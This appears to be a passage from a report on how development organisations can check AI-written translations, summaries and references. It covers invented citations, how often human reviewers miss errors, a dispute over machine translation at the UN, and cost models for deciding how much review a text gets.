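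A user can ask the tool where a claim came from, but it may only then look for a source and offer one that roughly fits. K4DD's researchers had similar trouble. Avis and colleagues report that 38% of the researchers' statements about the chat tool's verifiability were negative, compared with 11% for the research assistant, which is built to search academic papers and help users check sources. Each percentage is based on at most nine products.

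*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) shows how much a model may invent when it has little information. The researchers had models write autobiographical entries for 60 days in a real person's life, then compared the entries with records of those days. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 received a prompt, a template with some example days and a quotation for each day. Both failed verification on all 60 days, no better than the model that wrote the original entries in 2025. The test is narrow because it covers only one person's life, and the paper reports that the ratings were not kept blind before the final round. The task also almost required invention, because the models had no way of knowing what had happened.

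Charity fundraisers sometimes ask an AI tool for a story that needs more facts than they provide. If a fundraiser asks for 300 words about a farmer but gives only her name, her village and the fact that she received seeds, the tool will invent details about her children and her harvest. Nobody at head office can check these details. The field officer who met her can, but it would be quicker to ask him for six more facts before drafting, then delete anything he didn't supply.

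Software can check some parts of a draft without any judgement. A simple program can list every number in the draft and mark those that don't appear in the notes. It can do the same for the names of people, places and organisations, and confirm that each citation has an entry in the reference list, as VoxDev already does with AI. This would catch the figure of 210 villages, but not a number from the notes used in the wrong place, such as 66% for the villages without reminders.

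AI drafts may also drop words that express caution. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine learning abstracts from before and after language models came into use, and found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" had become 22.8% less frequent. The finding doesn't prove that AI removed them, and it covers only one field. Still, a writer whose notes contain "may" can check in seconds whether it remains in the draft.

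### Invented references

In *Using ChatGPT to conduct a literature review*, Haman and Školník (2023) advised researchers not to use ChatGPT, which had invented most of the papers it listed. Two years later, they recommended it after testing Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and reads pages before it writes.

The change makes sense because the tools produce references differently. The 2023 version chose likely words, so it often gave a plausible title and plausible authors for a paper that didn't exist. Deep Research can copy the details from a page it has found.

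AI can still invent references when it has nothing to copy. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* used the same search terms for both methods on the topic of dental implants. The manual search found 124 articles and Deep Research found 114. The articles in Deep Research's final selection were all real, but it reported choosing 13 and listed only 11. When the researchers asked about the other two, it made up two articles. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models on 93 questions about stem cells and found 5 invented articles from ChatGPT-4o and 15 from Grok 3. Some of ChatGPT's invented titles closely resembled those of real papers, so a checker who only glanced at the search results might have accepted them.

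Researchers have failed to catch many invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They searched two large databases for the title of each reference and matched 95.1% of them, then cleaned up the remaining titles and searched for them on Google Scholar. Typing errors and obscure sources had always left some references unmatched, so they counted only the increase since language models became common. They estimated that papers in four large collections would contain about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

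The rate of invented references was highest on SSRN, a site for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. It reached 1.91% there in August 2025, or about one reference in fifty, while the other three collections stayed below 0.4%. Many papers contained a few invented references among mostly real ones. If a list of 50 has one invented entry, a checker who looks up three at random has a 6% chance of finding it. It makes more sense to check every entry, since software can do most of the checking.

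Unmatched references tended to appear in papers by researchers who had published less, and were less common in papers by large teams. Invented references disproportionately credited prominent scholars, so a familiar name does not show that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past the moderators of arXiv, a large site for scientific papers. Of the non-existent references in biology papers that later appeared in journals, 85.3% remained in the published versions.

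Automatic matching of references against academic databases will work less well for development organisations. Their briefs cite project evaluations, ministry statistics and reports by local charities, many of which are in no such database. A program would report these as missing, and after repeated false alarms a busy editor might ignore a correct warning. A person therefore has to look up the unmatched entries, and the organisation should keep a copy of any source that exists only as a file on a colleague's computer. Somebody also has to open the matched publications to check that they support the claims, because a match proves only that a publication exists.

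### Deloitte's reports for governments

In July 2025 the Australian employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed to a colleague a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. He then found other academic works that didn't exist, and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

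In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Rudge became suspicious because he knew a colleague's work, but an assistant with no legal training could have found the same errors. Checking 150 references at one minute each takes two and a half hours, and searching the judgment for the quoted words takes a few minutes more. These checks would have cost very little compared with the fee.

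A month later, a Canadian news site reported that Deloitte's health workforce plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which had cost about C$1.6 million, also cited papers that didn't exist. Deloitte replied that AI had not written the plan and that staff had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations. If so, someone had the claims first and then asked a tool for references to support them. Aid ministries and UN agencies commission similar reports from consultants, and anyone writing a brief under time pressure can easily do the same.

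Correcting the reference list doesn't fix a text that contains invented citations. Rudge pointed out that the revised Australian report had replaced some invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. An editor who finds an invented citation should therefore delete the sentence it supports unless someone can show where the claim came from.

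## How reliably human reviewers find errors

The comparison of a two-minute, a ten-minute and a full check assumed that the checker overlooks nothing. Real checkers miss errors that they would recognise at once if someone pointed them out. The detection rate is the share of consequential errors that a review finds. If a batch of translated leaflets contains 20 such errors and the reviewer finds 12, her detection rate is 60%, and the other eight reach the public.

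An organisation that only records its reviewers' corrections can't tell how many errors they missed, but it can estimate the number by adding a second reviewer. Suppose Amina and Joseph check the same leaflets without seeing each other's notes. Amina finds 12 errors, Joseph finds 10, and six are on both lists. Amina caught six of the ten errors Joseph found, so her detection rate is about 60% and the leaflets contain about 20 errors (12 ÷ 0.6). Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. No development bank, UN agency or charity appears to have published a detection rate for its checks on AI text, so the best measurements come from elsewhere.

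### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. A programme officer might query an odd figure from a new intern but accept it from a tool that has been right the last forty times. Anchoring is a related problem. If she reads "reminders increase vaccination" in an AI summary before she opens the study, that sentence becomes her starting point, and she will probably look for passages that support it and find some.

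Reviewers miss more errors as they tire. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for rare double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within about half an hour. A reviewer on her thirtieth leaflet is in a similar position, and she is less likely to take a break if she has a deadline.

When the prose is smooth, she also has no sign that something is wrong, as with the five spoonfuls of syrup. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, which relays BBC interviews, describes an error that the medical translator Carol Bereuter came across. AI had translated the Greek letter μ, for "micro", as "milli" in a medical text, which made the dose a thousand times too high.

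### Experts with a draft in front of them

The closest measurement comes from medicine. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 patient messages in a simulated system that supplied AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

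These reviewers knew the subject and could edit freely, yet they found only about one in three errors. The sample was small and the patients were not real. Doctors might take more care with real patients, or less when they have many other messages to answer.

A second experiment tested whether trained users still follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, but the course clearly didn't protect the doctors fully.

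arXiv's moderators did no better, and missed invented references in papers posted there. Moderators have never had the job of looking up every reference, so this isn't quite a fair test of reviewers, but it does show how errors get through when an organisation assumes that somebody will notice them.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and helps to explain when a human checker improves the result. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together raised performance where people were better than the AI, but lowered it where the AI was better, because people overruled good answers and accepted bad ones.

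A nurse who corrects a poor Fongbe leaflet is in the first situation. A programme officer with rusty Russian who tries to improve a good Russian translation may well be in the second. Most of the experiments involved decisions, such as classifying images, with tools from before mid-2023, and the few that involved creating content had better results. The experiments are a reason to consider who does the checking, not an argument against checking.

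In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they give people a job the evidence suggests they can't do. The requirement then makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts the blame to the person checking it. Green wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they rely on it. He was writing about government decisions, not leaflets and briefs, but the two experiments with doctors support his conclusion.

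A review that finds a third of the errors is still useful, and for a medical leaflet it may be very useful. The danger is that an organisation will assume the review found them all and therefore give AI riskier texts.

### When the tool gets better

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, people get used to answering "no".

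The 30% figure comes from searching pictures, so it can't be applied directly to translated leaflets. But if reviewers of text also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, a more accurate AI makes its remaining errors harder to catch. For example, an old tool might put a consequential error in 100 of 1,000 leaflets. If reviewers find 80% of them, 20 get through. A new tool might make only 30 such errors, but if reviewers find only half because most of the text they see is clean, 15 get through. A 70% reduction in the tool's errors would then reduce the errors that reach readers by only 25%. If reviewers found only one in three, as the doctors did in the message experiment, 20 errors would get through, the same number as with the old tool.

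Checking doesn't take less time either. At half an hour per leaflet, the reviewers spend 500 hours with either tool, but they find an error about every six hours with the old one and about every 33 hours with the new one.

A more accurate AI tool can lower the quality of the final result. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations on job applications. Recruiters with the more accurate AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one, because they put in less time and effort. This was a single experiment, and it tested job applications rather than translations, summaries or drafts. If reviewers make fewer corrections from one month to the next, a manager can't tell from that alone whether the tool has improved or the reviewers are checking less carefully.

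### The dispute at the United Nations

At a press briefing on 24 November 2026, UN spokesperson Stéphane Dujarric was asked whether AI was replacing UN staff. He said it was meant to make people more efficient, not to eliminate jobs, and that the UN used it in analysis and translation, but "always, always with a human in the loop". When pressed, he acknowledged that the UN had cut staff by about 20% the year before and said that technology had led to posts being eliminated.

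Naïma Abdellaoui (2026) quoted and answered these remarks a week later in *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, an opinion article published by the Inter Press Service. She revises translations at the UN's Geneva office and represents staff in its union. She argues that AI can displace jobs without anyone being dismissed. Posts stay empty when translators retire, and management has raised productivity standards, partly because it expects technology to speed up the work. In her view, a translator who approves more and more machine text under tighter deadlines does not exercise meaningful oversight and only becomes "the last person to carry the blame".

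Abdellaoui would benefit from more posts and from the collective bargaining she calls for, and she gives no figures for the old or new standards. The UN's leaders have an interest in presenting the cuts as harmless. The UN's own statistics, prepared for its Committee on Conferences (United Nations, 2025), cover the years up to 2024 and support part of what she says. The table below includes the number of words that a second person revised for every 100 words translated, calculated from these statistics.

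| UN office | Words per translator per day, 2020 | Words per translator per day, 2024 | Words revised per 100 translated, 2019 | Words revised per 100 translated, 2024 | Vacant translation posts, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2,182 | 2,253 | 21 | 9 | 23% |
| Geneva | 1,914 | 2,527 | 25 | 13 | 10% |
| Vienna | 2,211 | 2,702 | 28 | 6 | 16% |
| Nairobi | 1,814 | 2,339 | 49 | 27 | 6% |

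Translators produced more each day in all four offices. In Geneva, output per translator rose by 17% in 2024. These figures measure output, not the standard that management sets, and they end almost two years before Abdellaoui wrote. The revision figures are also rough, because revision covers only text translated in-house, while the translation totals may include work by contractors.

Across the four offices, the UN translated 9% fewer words in 2024 than in 2019 but revised 59% fewer. Most of the fall in revision came before 2023, so today's language models didn't start it. It came from self-revision, in which an experienced translator checks her own work and nobody else does. Before 1981, every translation went from a junior translator to a senior reviser. In the late 1990s, the United Nations warned in a report to the General Assembly that, without corrective measures, the loss of quality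 from heavy use of self-revision would outweigh the gains. Review by a second person was therefore already becoming less common when AI reached these services, and for much of the text the "human in the loop" is now one person.

The vacancies are also due to the UN's cash shortage, and many translators' posts would probably have stayed empty even without language models. A draft resolution in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Conferences for 2025* (2025) expresses concern about how measures to deal with the shortage have affected recruitment for the UN's language services. Spending on temporary translators fell by half between 2023 and 2024. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reported that the 2026 budget largely followed a proposal to cut almost 19% of posts across the Secretariat.

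The UN is counting on technology to make up for some of its missing staff. UN News (2025) quotes the Secretary-General listing automation among the ways to protect core work and service quality during the cuts. UN budget advisers recalled being told that machine translation was speeding up the work and helping the department cope with its workload. It seems that a lack of money caused most of the cuts and that AI made them easier to defend.

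In the UN's 2024 survey, users rated translated documents "good" or "very good" in 403 of 451 ratings, and "poor" or "very poor" in only seven. These ratings are evidence that the documents are usable, but they are weak evidence of how reliably reviewers find errors, because a delegate who reads only the French version has no reason to notice a fluent mistranslation.

Abdellaoui asks whether anyone has independently measured the gains in all six official languages and counted the time spent finding and fixing AI errors. The UN does not appear to have published such a measurement, and it breaks down its productivity figures by city, not by language. Both sides would learn more from having outside revisers recheck a few hundred finished pages against the originals than from exchanging more statements. The UN's model policy on AI in language services is non-binding, so it does not oblige management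 to commission such a check.

### Time, and the right to reject a draft

Reviewers need enough time per page, and an organisation can set this in advance. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* reports that the EU's Translation Centre expects contractors to translate up to 10 pages per person a day, fully post-edit up to 15, or lightly post-edit up to 20. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 48 minutes a page for translation, 32 for full post-editing and 24 for light post-editing.

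Those are the maximum speeds. Over six months, the Centre expects a full-time linguist to be able to post-edit 800 pages, which is between six and seven each working day, or about 75 minutes a page. An aid agency that plans its year at the maximum speed is therefore assuming more than twice the pace the Centre expects a linguist to sustain. Slator gives no error detection rate for either speed, so these figures don't show how many more errors a linguist would catch at the slower one.

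Some evidence suggests that extra time helps. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time were less likely to stay anchored to a wrong AI prediction, though their task took only seconds. Sensitive texts and languages in which AI is weaker probably also deserve more time. However, the United Nations job notice *Senior Reviser, English* asks the Geneva revisers who handle exceptionally sensitive and complex texts to exceed the required workload standards, which would probably leave them less time for each text.

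Abdellaoui also wants staff to have the right to reject unreliable AI output without retaliation. Most reviewers formally have this right already, but using it takes extra time. At the Centre's maximum speeds, a reviewer who gives up on a bad draft after 10 minutes and translates the page herself needs 58 minutes, 26 more than she has. After five such pages she is more than two hours behind and may be more willing to accept the next bad draft.

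*Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than enthusiasts did. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. The right to reject a draft is therefore of little use unless the employer counts the extra time as normal work. Managers could also use a record of rejected drafts by language to see where the tool is failing.

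### Paying by the hour

Freelance translators often work for a fixed price per word or page, so they earn less per hour when they check more carefully. For example, if a charity pays $12 for a page that takes two hours to correct and check, the translator earns $6 an hour. If she spends a third hour confirming the sources, she earns $4 an hour.

OKA pays its Wikipedia translators by the hour for this reason. According to *Ten thousand translated articles*, OKA sets no quotas and pays no bonuses for volume. It monitors output mainly to detect anomalies, and unusually high output has sometimes been an early sign that someone's work needed a closer look. This is a sensible way to use productivity figures, and nearly the opposite of what Abdellaoui describes at the UN.

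OKA has no comparison group on piece rates, so its results can't show how much hourly pay helps. Hourly pay isn't enough on its own, because some of these translators still published fabricated citations. OKA's founder says that well under 1% of the articles were flagged for such problems, but that counts only the problems somebody noticed, and the true share may be much higher. Hourly pay also gives people a reason to work slowly, and a charity with little money has to weigh that, although slow checking does much less harm than careless checking.

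### Checklists, planted errors and separate checks

A checklist replaces a general instruction to check a text with specific questions, such as whether the summary gives the place, the sample and the people left out. The best-known evidence comes from surgery, where Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant improvement in a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario. A common explanation is that staff in some hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks, which an editor can do just as easily.

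Checking probably works better if the reviewer writes her own notes before she sees the draft. She might note the study's main result and its two biggest limitations, then compare her notes with the AI summary. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, some of whom had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. Those who decided first relied less on wrong advice than people who only received an explanation with it. They also liked the process less, so staff may need persuading.

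Figures and quotations deserve a separate check, in which the reviewer looks at nothing else, because numbers are easy to miss when reading good prose. VoxDev's editors do this for quotations when they listen to the podcast again. There seems to be no good experiment on how much a separate check adds, but it takes only minutes. The check has to include units. A program that compares only the numbers in two texts would miss the error in the dose that Bereuter saw, where the number was right but "micro" had changed.

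Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how well a reviewer finds mistakes. A manager inserts known mistakes into some drafts and counts how many the reviewer corrects. Airports test their screeners in the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

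A small organisation should treat the score as a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could be from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%, but planting 100 realistic errors is a lot of work. The errors should also resemble the ones the tool makes, because a reviewer who spots a misspelt country may still miss an omitted warning. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before publication. If managers use the scores to punish people, reviewers will look for the planted errors and neglect the rest.

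### Keeping the skills that checking needs

A reviewer can only recognise a wrong term if she knows the right one, and people usually learn terms by doing the work themselves. Doctors who examine the bowel for growths seem to have become worse at finding them without AI after they began using it to highlight them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced the tool. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes between the two periods may explain the drop. No comparable study of translators or editors seems to exist.

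At the UN, revision has also been a form of training. According to the Geneva job notice, senior revisers should give feedback that helps others become "autonomous, self-revising translators". There is now less than half as much revision as in 2019, so junior staff presumably get less of that feedback. Abdellaoui asks who will supervise the machines if new translators mainly approve machine output. The UN still recruits, and competitive examinations put 65 language professionals on its reserve lists in 2024, but being on a list does not guarantee a post.

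Aid agencies mostly depend on freelance translators, and some of them are leaving. Realtid cites a survey by the Swedish union DIK in which 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get work, and a third had changed career or were considering it. Sweden is not typical of the market for Hausa or Dari translation, which had too few translators to begin with. But an agency that stops commissioning translations in a language for three years may have nobody left to check machine translations when it needs them checked.

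Translating or summarising some texts without AI would keep people in practice. If a translator does one page in ten from scratch, her average time per page rises by about 5% at the Centre's maximum speeds, from 32 minutes to just under 34. The organisation could also regularly compare these human translations with the tool's.

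## How to set the level of review

The level of review is how much human checking a text gets. An organisation can publish AI texts unchecked, check a sample of them, have one person check each text in full, or add a full check by a second specialist. More checking removes more errors but reduces the savings from using AI. A small cost model helps an organisation find the balance and identify which facts it needs to decide.

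### The price of a check and the price of an error

Suppose an aid agency wants a French version of a short report. It can pay a translator, publish an AI translation without review, or pay someone to review it first. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Cost of human translation | $300 |
| A | Cost of AI translation | $5 |
| c | Cost of a review, including corrections | $80 |
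| p | Chance that the AI translation has a consequential error | 0.20 |
| q | Chance that the human translation has one | 0.05 |
| d | Detection rate of the review | 0.7 |
| L | Loss if the error reaches readers | varies |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a text has at most one consequential error and that the reviewer corrects every error she finds. The expected cost of each option is the agency's spending plus the average loss from errors that reach readers:

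- human translation: H + qL
- AI without review: A + pL
- AI with review: A + c + p(1 − d)L

A reviewer who finds 70% of errors misses 30%, so her work cuts the chance that an error reaches readers from 20% to 6%. Review is worth paying for if A + c + p(1 − d)L is less than A + pL. The A on each side cancels out, and the condition becomes:

pdL > c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. In the example, pd is 0.14, so a review is worth its cost when an error would cause a loss of more than 80 ÷ 0.14, or about $571. That is also the average cost of finding one error, since a reviewer who checks 100 translations for $8,000 finds about 14 errors.

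Human translation is the cheapest of the three options when L is greater than (H − A − c) ÷ (p(1 − d) − q). It costs $215 more than reviewed AI and lowers the chance of a published error from 6% to 5%, so the extra money is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 215 ÷ 0.01, or $21,500.

| Loss from an error | AI without review | AI with review | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $45 | $97 | $310 |
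| $5,000 | $1,005 | $385 | $550 |
| $50,000 | $10,005 | $3,085 | $2,800 |

### Weaker reviewers

A detection rate of 70% may be too optimistic, since the doctors who reviewed AI replies to patients found only about a third of the errors. If the agency's reviewer finds 40%, review lowers the expected cost only when more than $1,000 is at stake, and human translation becomes cheaper than reviewed AI at about $3,070. A text with $5,000 at stake then needs a translator, because the expected cost of reviewed AI rises from $385 to $685.

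At the doctors' rate of one in three, reviewed AI is the best choice only where an error would cost between $1,200 and $2,580. Below a rate of about one in five, it is never the best choice, so the agency should publish unreviewed AI translations where an error would cost less than about $1,970 and hire a translator for everything else.

The upper limit is very sensitive to the detection rate. It falls from $21,500 to $10,750 if the reviewer finds 65% of errors. If she finds 75%, there is no upper limit, because a reviewed AI translation is then as accurate as the translator's and costs less. Few organisations could measure their reviewers this precisely, so they would do better to read $21,500 as "at least several thousand dollars".

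### Quick checks and second checks

Reviewers can also vary the time they spend. Suppose 20% of texts contain an error, a quick check costs $30 and finds 40% of errors, and a full check costs $80 and finds 70%. The quick check is worth doing when an error would cost more than $375. The full check costs $50 more and catches errors in another 6% of texts, so it is the better choice only when an error would cost more than about $833 (50 ÷ 0.06). An agency that compared the full check only with no check would set this threshold too low, at about $571.

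After the full check, 6% of translations still contain an error. If a second specialist also charged $80 and found 70% of these errors, she would be worth hiring when an error would cost more than about $1,900. She will probably find fewer, because these are the errors her colleague missed. If she finds 30%, the threshold rises to about $4,440.

The example compares reviewed AI translation with unreviewed human translation, which is unfair. With an $80 review that finds 70% of errors, human translation costs $380 and leaves an error in 1.5% of texts. The agency would then use one full check when an error would cost up to about $4,440, add a second specialist up to about $8,000, and pay for a reviewed human translation above that. Without the review, human translation becomes the best option only at $21,500.

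The UN has been cutting this kind of revision. On the same figures, revising a human translation is worth paying for if an error would cost more than about $2,290, and an error in a negotiated text could easily cost more than that.

### Sampling, and Deming's rule

The agency can estimate p by checking a random sample of translations and counting how many contain a consequential error. If staff choose the texts themselves, they may pick the ones they already suspect, which would make the estimate too high. The sample needs a more careful check than ordinary texts get, because missed errors would make the estimate too low.

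A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 10 of 50 translations contain an error, the true rate is probably between 11% and 33%, and the loss per error above which review saves money could be from about $350 to $1,040. Even if none of the 50 contains an error, the true rate could be as high as 6%. An agency that publishes 1,000 translations a year can easily justify the expense of checking a sample, because reviewing them all would cost $80,000. A charity that publishes 20 a year can't learn much from a sample, and might do better to ask a larger agency for its results in the same language.

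Organisations need separate samples for each language and task, and a new sample whenever the supplier changes the model. But to decide between one review and none, they need only the product pd, the share of texts in which their usual reviewer finds a consequential error. An editor who has recorded her corrections already has this figure.

Factories faced the same decision long before AI. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality in manufacturing, compared the cost of inspecting one part with the cost of letting a faulty part into the finished product. A factory should inspect every part if the share of faulty parts is above the first cost divided by the second, and none if it is below. In the symbols used here, Deming's condition for inspecting everything is p > c/L, which is the condition for review with a detection rate of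 100%. If a reviewer caught every error, paying her $80 would be worthwhile once an error cost $400.

Deming's rule is to check everything or nothing, because the expected gain or loss from checking is the same for every item. If reviewing a translation saves an average of $20 after the cost of the review, reviewing 100 saves $2,000 and reviewing 50 saves only $1,000. Checking every second text is therefore poor protection against errors, but sampling is still the way to estimate the error rate, p, and to notice when it changes.

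The rule assumes that faults occur independently and at a steady rate. If an agency can sort its texts by risk, it should apply the rule to each group separately. In the Pali translations, the fifth that changed most in back-translation contained about two-thirds of the major errors. If sorting worked as well for the agency, p would be about 67% for the riskiest fifth and 8% for the rest. Review would be worth its cost for the riskiest texts if a fault would cause a loss of more than about $170, and for the others if the loss would exceed about $1,390.

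### Guessed losses

The loss, L, is the least certain number in the calculation, because there are no standard figures for the loss from a mistranslated leaflet. But the agency often needs to know only whether L is above or below a limit. With the original reviewer, reviewed AI is the best of the three options when L is between $571 and $21,500, so an estimate of $3,500 could be six times too high or too low without changing the decision. A good estimate matters more when the reviewer is poor. With the reviewer who finds 40% of errors, even the best-placed estimate can be wrong by a factor of only about 1.75 without changing the decision.

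One way to estimate the total harm from an error is to multiply the number of people affected by the harm to each. The error on the cash registration page wasted 2,400 hours of applicants' time in thirty days. At $2 an hour, that time was worth $4,800, so the page needed a review. If readers had reported the error and the agency had corrected it after three days, the loss would have been $480, and a review would have cost slightly more than it saved.

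The $2 hourly rate in this estimate is a moral choice as well as an economic one. At $20 an hour, three days of the same error would cost $4,800, so an agency that values people's time at local wages will check texts for poor readers less than texts for rich ones. An agency that finds this unacceptable can use one hourly rate for all its readers.

The calculation also assumes that the agency can afford a translator. For many languages, the alternative to an AI translation is no translation. Suppose that without a leaflet in their language, families would miss a vaccination day and lose $1,500 in total, and that an error in the leaflet would cost them $5,000. An unreviewed AI translation has an expected cost of $1,005 if p is 20%, which is better than no leaflet. If p is 40%, the expected cost is $2,005 and the families would be better off without it. An agency therefore can't claim that an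 unreviewed translation is better than none unless it has some idea of how often the tool is wrong.

### Shared errors and rare disasters

The case for sampling is stronger when the tool may repeat an error across many texts. Suppose an agency has 50 short notices, and an error in any one of them would cost $100. Considered separately, none justifies an $80 review. But if there is a 10% chance that the tool has translated "grant" as "loan" in all of them, the agency risks losing $5,000. A reviewer who reads one notice, with a 70% chance of spotting the mistake, would prevent an average loss of $350 for that $80. So someone should read at least one text from every batch before publication, even where Deming's rule would favour no inspection.

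Averages are also misleading when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 each, and the other one costs $2 million because a leaflet gives the wrong dose. The average loss is about $2,100, which is more than enough to justify a review. But if an agency had seen 200 errors, there would be an 82% chance that none of them was the $2 million one. In that case, its records would show an average loss of $100, and it would stop reviewing.

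A small charity may never publish enough texts to see a rare error, so better records won't solve this problem for it. It also couldn't survive a $2 million loss, however unlikely. Many people would object to weighing a child's death against reviewers' wages. It is safer to decide in advance that certain content, such as doses, deadlines, eligibility rules and evacuation instructions, always gets a full check, whatever the estimated average loss.

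### When other people bear the loss

An agency can calculate correctly and still harm its readers if it counts only its own losses. Suppose an error on the registration page costs applicants $4,800 and the agency $200 in phone calls. Counting only its own costs, the agency spends an average of $45 without review and $97 with it, so skipping review saves it $52. When applicants' losses are included, skipping review raises the expected cost from $385 to $1,005.

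In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this kind of gap. They argue that AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, while the cost of verifying it stays high because verification takes human time. They calculate this cost as the expert's wage multiplied by the time before the truth about a piece of work comes out, divided by her experience. They compare it with a budget, the most anyone would pay to make the work safe. For the French report, the agency's budget for a review is pdL.

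They call work that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm there can profit from unverified output while other people carry the risk, as the agency does when it saves its $52. They want liability rules that make the firm pay for such harm. These would be hard to apply to a registration page, since applicants who have lost a cash payment are unlikely to sue the agency that offers it.

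The simpler cost model is more useful if it includes how long an error takes to discover. Someone may notice a wrong address within days, but a ministry may take years to learn that it funded the wrong programme because of a bad summary. Meanwhile, the agency keeps using the tool without learning how often it fails.

Catalini and colleagues also point out that experts may charge so much that their speed doesn't make verification cheaper. A novice who takes four hours at $20 an hour costs $80, while an expert who takes one hour at $100 an hour costs $100. But Catalini and colleagues' formula has no separate term for the share of errors a reviewer finds. If there is an average of one error for every five reviews, and the novice finds 40% of errors and the expert 70%, an agency would pay $1,000 for each error the novice finds and about $714 for each error the expert finds.

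The paper is purely theoretical, and its model assumes that AI work adds nothing to useful output if it is too expensive to verify. That assumption is too strict for routine text. An unverified summary of an internal email might still save its reader a dollar's worth of time, even if verifying it would cost $5. Catalini and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots.

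### Written rules

Staff won't estimate seven quantities for every email, so most organisations need a short rule. The US Code of Federal Regulations has one for health programmes that receive federal money, in *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

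This rule accounts for the chance of an error as well as the stakes, because technical or figurative language is harder to translate. It also accounts for losses to outsiders, since officials who assess a programme's compliance must give substantial weight to how important each communication is to the person who needs it in another language. The rule does less to ensure that errors are detected, because it requires a qualified reviewer but sets no minimum review time.

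The translation requirement is still in force, and it was still in the Code in July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the ruling affects only provisions on gender identity.

An earlier version of the rule was stricter. Slator reported that it accepted automated translation of any written document only if a qualified translator reviewed and edited the result. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when the health department proposed the present version in 2022, it said every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for real use. Those studies covered tools that are now very old. But even if p fell from 20% to 2% in the example, a review would still be worth paying for when an error would cost more than about $5,700,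 and an error in a patient's consent form could cost far more.

A development organisation would have trouble copying the rule exactly, because it often works in languages with few qualified translators. It could instead let any fluent reader check most notices and keep qualified translators for medical and legal texts.

WHO's rule is simpler to apply, because it depends mainly on whether a text is internal or external. But two of the three risks WHO cites to justify it, legal issues and reputational damage, fall on the organisation itself. How much a text matters to its reader, the test in the American rule, is a better question for staff to ask.

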